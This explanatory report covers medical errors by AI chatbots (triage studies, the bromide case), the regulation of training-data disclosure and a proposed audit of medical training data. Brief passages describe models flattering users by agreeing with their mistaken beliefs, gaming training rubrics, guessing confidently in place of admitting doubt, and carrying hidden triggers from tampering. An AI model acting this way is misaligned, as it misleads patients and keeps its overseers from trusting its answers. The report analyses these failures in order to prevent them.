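In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original 60 descriptions without the extra variations. With the original wording and answer format, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers about asthma and ketoacidosis. When they rewrote the descriptions as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It was 21%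 when the models answered the same rewritten descriptions with a single letter.

The free-form answers scored as errors were all classified as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without findings, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. AI judges had to assign this advice to one of the four options. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-form answers made the need for more urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, which is reasonable in a conversation but hard to score from one message.

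The answer format can also change the result in the other direction. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues created, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of 25 answers with letters and in all 25 with free text, while two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

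The doctor who checked the replication's scoring did not agree that the original asthma case required immediate emergency care. Some of ChatGPT Health's most stable "errors" may therefore be defensible advice. The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, so it cannot show that the original result was wrong. But it is good evidence that a figure like 52% depends heavily on how researchers ask for and score answers. OpenAI has also changed the product since the triage test, introducing Health in ChatGPT six months later, in July, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

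### Questions that attract misinformation, and ordinary users

Another 2026 study reported worse results, but for much older models. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic (HealthDay, *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics*, 2026).

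The team published the study in April 2026 but asked the chatbots its questions in February 2025. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) adds that the researchers designed their prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. We therefore cannot infer that a fifth of chatbots' answers to ordinary health questions are highly problematic today.

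OpenAI's data suggests that ChatGPT's health answers are improving quickly. In June 2026, the company reported that the share of these answers with at least one possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. Automated monitors flagged the problems. OpenAI gave only the relative change, so the remaining error rate is unknown.

A model that does well on its own may still fail to help people. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, describes a trial led by the Oxford Internet Institute that gave 1,298 UK adults one of ten medical scenarios each. When researchers gave the models, which included GPT-4o, the full scenario, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than a control group that used other sources. Participants often left out important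 details, and they did not always pick the right suggestion from the replies. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

### The bromide case

In August 2025, three doctors published the case of a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself after consulting ChatGPT. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations after three months on a new diet. To cut out chloride, a component of table salt, he had replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. According to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, his bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, when the normal maximum is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

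The physical cause is clear, but the chatbot's role is uncertain. The doctors never saw the man's conversations and so could not verify the exchange, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes. They could only estimate that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible, but he may have asked a quite different question.

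Even if ChatGPT did suggest bromide, the suggestion could have come from accurate chemistry pages, since bromide can replace chloride in some chemical reactions and cleaning products. The mistake would then have been applying this chemistry to a diet. If the man never mentioned food, his prompt lacked an essential detail. If he did, the response should have challenged his belief that he needed to remove chloride from his diet and included a warning that bromide is toxic. He had also studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself, so he may have read more into a vague answer than it supported.

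In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the mistake, but Illingworth found that their health answers left things out. The improvement may have come from better data, added safety training or search, or news reports about the case in newer models' training data, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

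### Why an error rarely reveals its cause

None of these studies can trace an error to a particular piece of training data, because the companies do not publish the data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model's training data only as "diverse datasets". A Medical Brief article about the triage study includes a similar complaint about ChatGPT Health: "we don't really know what is embedded into its models".

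Perfect training data would not eliminate errors either. Kalai and colleagues prove this by imagining a collection of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen errors. Someone sorts them into true and false according to how probable the model makes each one. The error rate of the model's own writing is then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

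where δ measures miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. If the sorting went wrong for 5% of statements about drug doses, and each question had far more wrong answers than right ones, at least about 10% of the doses the model wrote would be wrong.

The problem is greatest for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models may make similar errors on doses of rarely used drugs. Even if a doctor verified every page about such a drug, there could still be too little text for the model to learn the dose.

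Kalai and colleagues argue that models give confident guesses instead of answering "I don't know" because of how tests are graded. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a guess with a 45% chance of being right earns 0.45 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same guess would average 0.45 − 0.55 × 9 = −4.5 points, and declining to answer would be better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score answers only as right or wrong. Preference training can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

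This theory explains why a model sounds confident better than why it picks a particular wrong answer. It fits the three different birthdays well but ChatGPT Health's asthma answers less well, because 28 of the 32 recommended the same level of care, often on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Those answers suggest that the model had learned, from its training or from OpenAI's instructions, to treat speaking in full sentences as a reassuring sign.

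Retrieval is a plausible cause of some errors in the five-chatbot study, since the open web has many unreliable pages about stem cells and nutrition. As with bixonimania, a chatbot may have found a false claim while answering. Retrieval is a less likely cause in the triage test, because every prompt included an instruction to use only the information in the message.

Missing details probably explain much of the poor performance in the Oxford trial, where the same models did far better when given the full scenario. But they do not explain the five ketoacidosis errors, which all occurred when the description included laboratory results. Several of those answers cited normal readings, such as potassium, as reassuring, so the extra information may have made the advice worse.

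A model may also agree with a user's mistaken belief. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces this partly to training on human preferences, because people tend to favour replies that agree with them. In the triage test, a remark playing down the symptoms raised the share of shifted answers in borderline cases from 3.3% to 13.3%. It made no significant difference in clear cases that needed prompt care, so agreement with the user does not seem to have caused the main errors in that study.

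Rewarding a model for guessing or for agreeing with users is a fault in how its training is supervised, even if every medical fact in the training data is correct. Having doctors check those facts would not fix either problem. Doctors could help by rewarding answers that express justified doubt or correct a patient's false belief.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the explanations by changing one condition at a time. Suppose the woman in the running example writes that her kidneys are weak and that she thinks she should stop taking metformin, and a chatbot tells her to stop.

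| Possible cause | Change to make | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for guessing | Allow "I don't know" and state a large penalty for wrong answers | The model declines or expresses doubt |
| Retrieval | Turn off web search | The wrong advice disappears |
| Missing details | Add her age, dose and eGFR of 38 | The model recommends halving the maximum dose |
| Agreement | Remove her opinion about stopping | The model recommends halving the maximum dose |
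| Outdated training text | Train a second copy without the old creatinine rule | Only the original copy gives the wrong advice |

Anyone with access to a chatbot's settings could make the first four changes. Two versions of each give 16 combinations, and asking the question 20 times per combination would produce 320 answers. That is enough to show large effects and whether the effect of one change depends on another. For example, the patient's opinion might matter only when she leaves out her eGFR. The penalty is the least reliable test because a model trained to guess may ignore the instruction.

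If the model still recommended stopping metformin when given full details, a neutral question and permission to decline, with web search off, its training would be the most likely cause. This would not show whether the error came from a web page, an example answer, an answer key or a preference. To find out, researchers would have to train matched copies that differed only in the suspect material, and repeat the training several times because chance can also make copies differ. Alber and colleagues used this method to study planted misinformation, and Ye and colleagues used it to study wrong answer keys, but both used small models. Pretraining a frontier model twice to explain one error would cost far too much. Its developer could more cheaply remove a suspect set of example answers or keys and repeat only the later stages of training. Outsiders cannot do this for a commercial chatbot without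 the developer's data and a saved copy of the model from before those stages.

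## What regulators and hospitals ask about training data

Without the developer's records, a hospital cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from a web page, an example answer or an answer key. Several laws and voluntary schemes now require or encourage companies to disclose some information about their training data. Most cover where the data came from and whether it represents the patients who will depend on the product. Fewer cover who labelled it, and none of those described here requires a clinician to check that the labels are medically correct.

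The most widely used products also fall outside the strictest rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not currently regulate commercial chatbots, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, so it does not review ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people ask about their health.

### Software that escapes the FDA's device rules

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January. The guidance itself is not binding, but the four conditions it interprets are law. To escape the device rules, software must meet all of them:

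1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

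A tool for doctors could meet these conditions in the metformin case by showing the patient's eGFR of 38 beside the current kidney guideline and listing the options. The eGFR counts as medical information because it is a single laboratory result, whereas continuous readings from a glucose monitor count as a pattern. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that recommends just that option, as long as the tool meets the other conditions.

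The exemption does not cover a tool that gives the same advice directly to the patient. The FDA regards such software as a device, although under other policies it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington criticises the agency for leaving out consumer tools and AI. General chatbots usually fall outside the device rules because their developers do not present them as medical products.

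The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they developed and tested the software. Clinicians should learn enough from this description to judge whether the data represents their own patients and whether the maker kept the development data separate from the validation data. They should also see the results of any clinical studies. These recommendations do not cover who labelled the data or whether a clinician checked it. A maker could follow them by listing the age, sex and hospital of every patient in a dataset, without mentioning that a language model had written all the answers.

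The second condition deals more directly with whether medical information is true. The FDA accepts guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and other information that is "independently verified and validated as accurate". It also recommends identifying sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version. This would help a doctor notice that advice on metformin was based on the old creatinine rule.

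However, these passages are about the information that software uses to make a recommendation, and the FDA does not explain how they apply to a model that learned medicine from trillions of words of web text. The maker of a metformin tool could argue that the guideline it displays is the basis for its advice. A critic could reply that the model's training affects how it interprets the guideline and what it adds. If the FDA agreed with the critic, few products built on general language models would qualify for the exemption.

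### What the FDA wants to know about devices

Companies that do make devices face more detailed questions. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices from development through to use. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* reproduces the draft's list of recommended documents. In a section on data management, makers would explain how they collected their development data, how they established the correct answers, and what expertise their labellers had. Of the FDA documents described here, this draft comes closest to recommending that makers disclose whether doctors checked the training supervision.

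The draft works best for devices with modest datasets. The maker of a tool trained on 5,000 chest X-rays can name the radiologists who labeled them and report how often they disagreed. The developer of a general language model cannot do this for its pretraining text, which has no labels in the usual sense, but could do it for the example answers, answer keys and rubrics used in later training.

The FDA's agenda in early 2026 put the final version of the guidance on its "B-list", the second tier of planned guidance. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, has said that the centre plans to issue it. She also said that all AI algorithms must learn from data that reflects the patients the device is for, MedTech Dive reported. In September, a lawyer told the same site that the FDA had not changed how it regulates AI tools that count as devices.

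Representative data can still be wrong. A dataset could include the right proportion of older women with diabetes and so meet Tarver's requirement, but if all their records followed the old creatinine rule, a model trained on it would learn outdated medicine.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. The FDA invited comments until 19 October and stressed that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what it describes.

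The most detailed summary of the FDA's discussion paper is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, and it has lobbied for some of the ideas in the FDA's paper. According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge risk on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

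Advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone ranks low on this grid, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. A chatbot that told the woman on metformin to halve her dose would also be directing her to act, even if it added "talk to your doctor". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), specific, personal advice can count as directive even without words like "should". The risk may also be higher when the user is a patient, who is less able than a doctor to spot a mistake.

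The FDA then proposes to test devices somewhat the way medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. Examiners can't test a trainee on every possible case, so they test a range of skills and then watch the trainee at work. The FDA would similarly begin with a large set of test questions covering up to ten areas of competence, chosen to suit the device. Four of these areas bear directly on the metformin question.

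| Area | What the FDA would test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | The device confidently applies the old creatinine rule |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and interactions | It leaves the patient on 2,000 mg |
| Calculation | Dosing by weight and kidney function, and unit conversions | It gives the same dose at an eGFR of 38 and 28 |
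| Reliability | Repeated and reworded questions | It recommends halving the dose once and stopping the drug the next time |

The maker might then test the device more realistically, by running it on past patients' data or in "shadow" mode, where it works alongside clinicians who do not see its answers. Other options are conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

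Medical experts would validate the scoring rubrics for these tests or base them on guidelines. The judges, including any AI judge, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. For questions with no single correct answer, the standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician.

All this expert review concerns the finished product. The FDA wants to assess the device as people will use it, not the foundation model (the general-purpose model it is built on) on its own. This is sensible because instructions, search tools and safety filters can change the answers a patient gets from the same model. But the training data then comes up only in a proposal for voluntary, confidential disclosure, so this approach relies heavily on whether tests of a device's output can replace checks of its training data.

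The FDA may take years to turn these ideas into rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. The FDA's new paper also leaves open which generative tools count as devices and how much evidence a maker would need at each level of risk.

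The FDA has little experience with medical devices that use language models. It has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September that none was a generative AI device. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which it says includes a narrow language-model function. The department and Innolitics may only be counting different things. Innolitics describes UpDoc as having a conversational interface but following a fixed protocol internally, and in 2024 the FDA applied the term "generative" only to devices where a generative model was integral to the output or function.

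### What the comments disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, *GenAI*), including some from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Several groups of healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is convincing for training data, since a doctor using a device cannot inspect it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but that hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly.

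Business groups are more worried about excessive regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents device makers, hospitals and developers of foundation models, among others. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports using the two risk scales to decide how much evidence a maker needs, but opposes making them a new system for classifying devices. It fears that a small difference in how a maker describes a device could lead to a large difference in what the FDA demands. It also opposes treating every tool for patients as riskier than one for doctors.

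The Chamber also dislikes the comparison with doctors' training, because a test of "competency" could suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when someone needs urgent care. The FDA would choose the areas to test according to each device's purpose, so in practice the two positions are closer than they seem.

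Opinions differ more sharply on timing. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch covers one version of a model and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It acknowledges that the change would save device makers money. According to Targeted News Service, the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before sale and also strengthen monitoring.

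Monitoring can miss errors that a model learned from its training data. The FDA's suggested methods include watching for drift, meaning a decline in performance over time. A model that learned the old creatinine rule would give the same wrong advice from the start, so there would be no drift to detect. Repeating the original tests would not help if they had missed the error the first time. The FDA also suggests having independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, which is more likely to find the error.

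Few of these arguments deal with training data directly. In an earlier round of comments, the American College of Radiology asked for minimum requirements on the diversity of training data and for documentation of foundation models, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. Requiring diverse data would not ensure that the data is correct. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, told the FDA that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for checking a design and monitoring it after sale, Healthcare Dive reported.

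### Why device makers often cannot answer

Suppose a start-up uses another company's language model to build a tool that drafts discharge plans, and a hospital that buys the tool asks where its advice about metformin came from. The start-up can describe the instructions and any example answers it gave the model, and the guidelines the tool searches. It usually cannot describe the web pages, answer keys or rubrics used to train the underlying model, because the other company chose them and has published little about them.

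The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisers, notes that companies building applications usually did not develop the foundation model, and that the datasets are often so large that even the model's developers typically cannot know everything in them. Disclosure rules can therefore bring out facts that a developer has kept secret, but if no one recorded which answer keys a doctor had checked, the developer cannot tell a hospital that asks.

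In the discussion paper, the FDA suggests filling part of this gap with a "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model's developer would send confidential information to the FDA and permit particular device makers to refer to it in their own applications. The FDA's reviewers could then read it without the device makers or the public seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to how the FDA handles drug capsules, whose manufacturer may want to keep the recipe from the drug company but must show it to the FDA.

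According to Hall Render and Innolitics, the file could include the provenance of the training data, known weaknesses, results on health tests, safety measures and a commitment to announce updates. Neither account mentions who labelled the data or whether experts checked it, although a developer could include this under provenance. The comparison with capsules is imperfect, because a capsule maker can analyse its gelatine and report what is in it, while a model developer may know which websites it used but not whether their medical advice was right.

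The file would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks some may disclose anyway to attract customers, because device makers would prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. Even then, having a file would not mean the model was approved for any medical use. The device maker would remain responsible for a product that includes a component it cannot inspect, and the hospital would still not see the file.

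Updates make the problem harder because a developer can change the model while the device maker's software stays the same. A description of last year's training data may then no longer apply. The FDA has asked how makers should detect such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for handling changes to a device, ranging from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Hall Render advises companies to negotiate contracts that include audit rights, control over versions and notice of updates, and Innolitics suggests fixing the version of the model that a device uses. But a small company may have little power to win such terms from a much larger supplier.

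### Disclosure rules for health records and AI developers

Some US rules apply whether or not a product is a medical device. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule for developers of certified health-record software, which most US hospitals use. From January 2025, developers that supplied a predictive tool with their software had to give users a standard set of facts about it, including how they selected the training data, how well the data represented different groups of patients, and how relevant it was to the place where clinicians would use the tool. The rule's definition of a predictive tool was broad enough to include language models that make recommendations. The rule did not require developers to say whether a clinician had confirmed the labels. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements.

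California's training-data law took effect on 1 January 2026. It is not specific to medicine and covers developers who offer generative AI to people in the state. They must publish a summary that includes the sources or owners of their datasets, the types of labels, whether they cleaned the data and whether they used synthetic data in development. A developer could comply by stating that some of its data has preference labels, without revealing whether doctors or crowd workers supplied them.

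### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act is the most demanding rule on the quality of training data. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval before sale. Software that informs treatment decisions generally falls into this group. Makers must manage how they collect, label and clean their data, and know where it came from. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the device's purpose.

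This is the only binding rule described here that directly addresses whether the data is correct. A maker that trained a kidney-dosing tool on answer keys from before 2016 would have trouble claiming that it had removed errors as far as possible. However, the Act does not require a doctor to check the data, and the meaning of "as far as possible" is very much open to dispute for a dataset that no one could read in full.

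As of December 2026, the rule did not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for them, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must publish a summary of their training content, which is why OpenAI released one for GPT-6 Astra. They must also tell companies that build on their models what type of data they trained on, where it came from and how they curated it. This second duty goes further than the FDA's voluntary file, because the start-up in the example would have a legal right to some answers. It does not cover most free, open-source models, which hospitals may prefer because they can run them on their own computers. It also does not require developers to list which labels an expert checked.

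In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software intended for a medical purpose under device regulations from 2002. In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should use data that represents the intended patients, keep training and test sets separate, and use the best available methods to establish the correct answers in reference datasets. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

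### What hospitals and journals can ask for

Hospitals can act before regulators do by refusing to buy products whose makers do not answer their questions. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on responsible AI use. It encourages hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether the data suits the patients the tool will serve. The Coalition also offers a model card, a standard form on which vendors can describe their development data and name any foundation model they used. A start-up can easily name the foundation model but may have to leave out most of the information about that model's training data.

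*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter check before a hospital starts using a model. The vendor would document that the training data came from reliable sources moderated by people, and that others could trace its origin and how the vendor prepared it. The hospital's IT security team would verify this, then confirm where the model itself came from and that it had passed tests for hidden triggers. A clinical committee would oversee tests of its medical performance. If a model failed, the hospital would investigate instead of simply rejecting it, since a late failure could be a sign of tampering.

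Goh and colleagues compare the proposal to requiring drug manufacturers to disclose where their ingredients come from. The check is practical for a hospital's own fine-tuning project, because a team that trains a model on patient notes can record which computer system each note came from and what period it dates from. The vendor of a commercial model trained on trillions of words could rarely provide enough evidence to pass. The proposal is conceptual, and Goh and colleagues report no trial of it in a hospital.

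The check is designed mainly to catch sabotage, so it is less likely to catch honest mistakes. An IT team following these standards would be right to approve a 2012 journal article that recommends the old creatinine rule. Under this scheme, clinicians examine the model's performance but never see the training data.

Medical journals can also ask researchers for more detail by having them follow TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist published in 2025 for studies of language models in healthcare. Researchers who follow it report where their data came from, how people or models labelled it, how many annotators took part and what their backgrounds were. These details are close to a full provenance for training data, but the checklist applies only to published studies. Researchers testing a commercial chatbot can usually supply the details for their test questions but not for the chatbot's training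 data.

The following table compares the rules and schemes as of December 2026.

| Rule or scheme | Who it applies to | Data sources | Labels | Expert review of training data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-support guidance | Makers of software for clinicians that want to avoid device rules | Describe the data and identify sources | Not covered | Not covered | Final since January 2026; not binding |
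| FDA draft on AI device lifecycles | Makers of AI devices | Describe how the data was collected | Explain how correct answers were established | Describe the labellers' expertise | Draft published January 2025; final version planned |
| FDA discussion paper | Nobody yet | Provenance, in a voluntary confidential file | Not specified | Not specified; experts would help judge the finished device | Comments closed 19 October 2026 |
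| Federal health-record rule | Developers of certified health-record software | Selection, representativeness and relevance | Not covered | Not covered | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed December 2025 |
| California training-data law | Developers offering generative AI in the state | Sources or owners, and any synthetic data | Types of labels | Not covered | In force since January 2026 |
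| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of most AI medical devices | Origin and collection | Labelling and cleaning; as free of errors as possible | Not specifically required | Not yet applicable to medical devices |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of these models | Public summary, plus provenance for companies building on the model | Curation methods only | Not covered | Applies since August 2025 |
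| UK, US and Canadian principles | Makers of machine-learning devices | Representative data | Best available methods for reference data | Not specifically required | Published 2021; not binding |
| Joint Commission guidance and Coalition for Health AI model card | Hospitals and vendors that choose to use them | Description of development data | Not a main focus | Not required | Voluntary |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Researchers publishing studies | Origin of the data | Method and number of annotators | Report annotators' background | Voluntary, unless a journal requires it |
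| Goh and colleagues' check | Nobody yet | Traceable, human-moderated sources | Not covered separately | Not required | Proposed October 2026 |

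## What an audit of training data would check

None of these rules includes a method for checking whether a model's training data is medically correct. An audit could check this, but its method would have to differ at each stage of training. A doctor can check a sample of answer keys, because each is short and usually has one right answer. This isn't possible for trillions of words of web text, so an auditor has to look at which sources the developer included.

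### A checklist for each stage

| Training material | What to establish | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Which sources the developer admitted, when it collected them and how it filtered them | Review the list of sources and search the text for known errors |
| Example answers | Who or what wrote each answer, who reviewed it and which version of a guideline it follows | Have doctors read a random sample, plus extra samples on dangerous topics |
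| Answer keys | Whether the keys are right | Work out a sample of answers again without seeing the keys |
| Rubrics | Whether training improved the answers or only the score | Grade the model on doctor-written criteria that the developer kept out of training |
| Labels made by a model | What evidence supports them, apart from the model that made them | Name an outside check for each group of labels, such as a guideline or a doctor |

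*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a log for each part of the pretraining corpus. The log would record the sources, how the developer collected them, any licence restrictions, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, the version used in training, and who allowed exceptions for particular sources. An auditor should look closely at the exceptions, because a clinic's sales pages could enter the corpus through one.

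Software can also search the corpus for errors doctors already know about. A search for pages that mention metformin near "1.4 mg/dL" would find many copies of the old creatinine rule, and the developer could remove them or label them with their dates. This takes little work, but it finds only the errors that somebody thought to look for.

Each example answer should list its author, reviewer and guideline version. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin et al., 2026) describes a medical training set that anyone can inspect. A language model wrote about 64% of it, partly from 46,469 clinical guidelines. Four doctors reviewed the instructions for that model and some of its output. In response to their comments, the team excluded weak sources such as WikiDoc and refined its rule against "outdated" content to keep treatments that are still standard where resources are scarce. An auditor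 therefore needs to know which country or setting a guideline applies to, as well as its date.

An audit of answer keys would best follow the blind recomputation that Ye and colleagues used on MedCalc-Bench. When a doctor's answer showed that the software had misunderstood a scoring rule, the team went on, after the doctors had finished, to correct the other keys that depended on that rule, including those no doctor had seen.

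Rubrics need a separate set of test criteria because a model can learn to satisfy the criteria it trains on. Doctors should write the test criteria, and the developer should keep those criteria hidden from anyone tuning the training.

When a model makes the labels, the outside check has to be independent of that model. A majority vote among the model's own answers doesn't count, however large. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used a different model as one of its checks on a Chinese training set. DeepSeek-R1 answered each question up to five times, and an expert panel reviewed the 6.4% of questions for which it never matched the answer key. This check catches keys that differ from DeepSeek-R1's answers, but it misses a wrong key when DeepSeek-R1 makes the same mistake.

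### A record for one dosing question

*Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology* (Mathes, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should report about a medical dataset, including its sources, collection dates, duplicates, licences and coding systems. These facts describe the dataset as a whole, so an auditor needs a record for each item to trace one wrong dose. Ding and colleagues kept such records, which included clinicians' scores for five qualities, the edit history and any decision by the expert panel.

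Here is what a record could contain for the metformin question. All the details of the review are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | KD-0417, version 3 |
| Use | Answer key for reinforcement learning; not in any test |
| Question | A 70-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes 2,000 mg of metformin a day. Her eGFR is stable at 38. How should her dose change? |
| Current key | Reduce to no more than 1,000 mg a day |
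| Source and licence | Written for this dataset in March 2026; free to reuse |
| Author of the first key | A language model, with its name and version: "Stop metformin" |
| Guideline | International kidney guideline on diabetes, 2022 edition, section on metformin |
| First review | Kidney specialist, hospital A, 12 March 2026: 1,000 mg, without seeing the key |
| Second review | Pharmacist, hospital B, 15 March 2026: 1,000 mg, without seeing the key |
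| Change | "Stop metformin" replaced; the model had applied the creatinine rule that US regulators dropped in 2016 |
| Disagreement | None about the dose; the pharmacist asked for the word "stable" |
| Related items | 14 other metformin questions by the same model, all sent for review |
| Next review | March 2027, or sooner if the guideline changes |

The last few fields matter most after something goes wrong. If one key contains a mistake, the auditor can use them to find 14 others that may share it. When a new edition of the guideline comes out, the developer can search for every key that relied on the old one. Neither would be possible if the record contained only "checked by a doctor".

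The record should also include the reviewer's experience. Of the 160 doctors who worked for Ding and colleagues, 47% were in their first or second year of residency. Doctors at that stage can catch many errors, but a hospital might want someone more senior to approve insulin doses.

Even a project built around records can publish confusing totals. Ding and colleagues report that 81% of the items they retained needed no edits, 16% needed revision and 3% had faults that led to their removal, but a removed item can't also be a retained one. The team also started with 362,130 items and kept 311,088, so about 14% dropped out. An auditor with the individual records could find out what happened.

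### How many items to check

Suppose a share *p* of the answer keys is wrong and a doctor checks *n* of them at random. Then

chance of finding no errors = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the keys are wrong, the chance that 300 random keys are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The number of error-free checks needed for that confidence is roughly 3 divided by the error rate to be ruled out.

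| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 |

A sample of 300 is about as informative for a million keys as for ten thousand, so sampling is a practical way to check even a large dataset. If the doctor finds three errors in the 300, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. These figures hold only if the doctor spots every error. A doctor who misses a fifth of the errors would need to check 375 keys to support the same conclusion.

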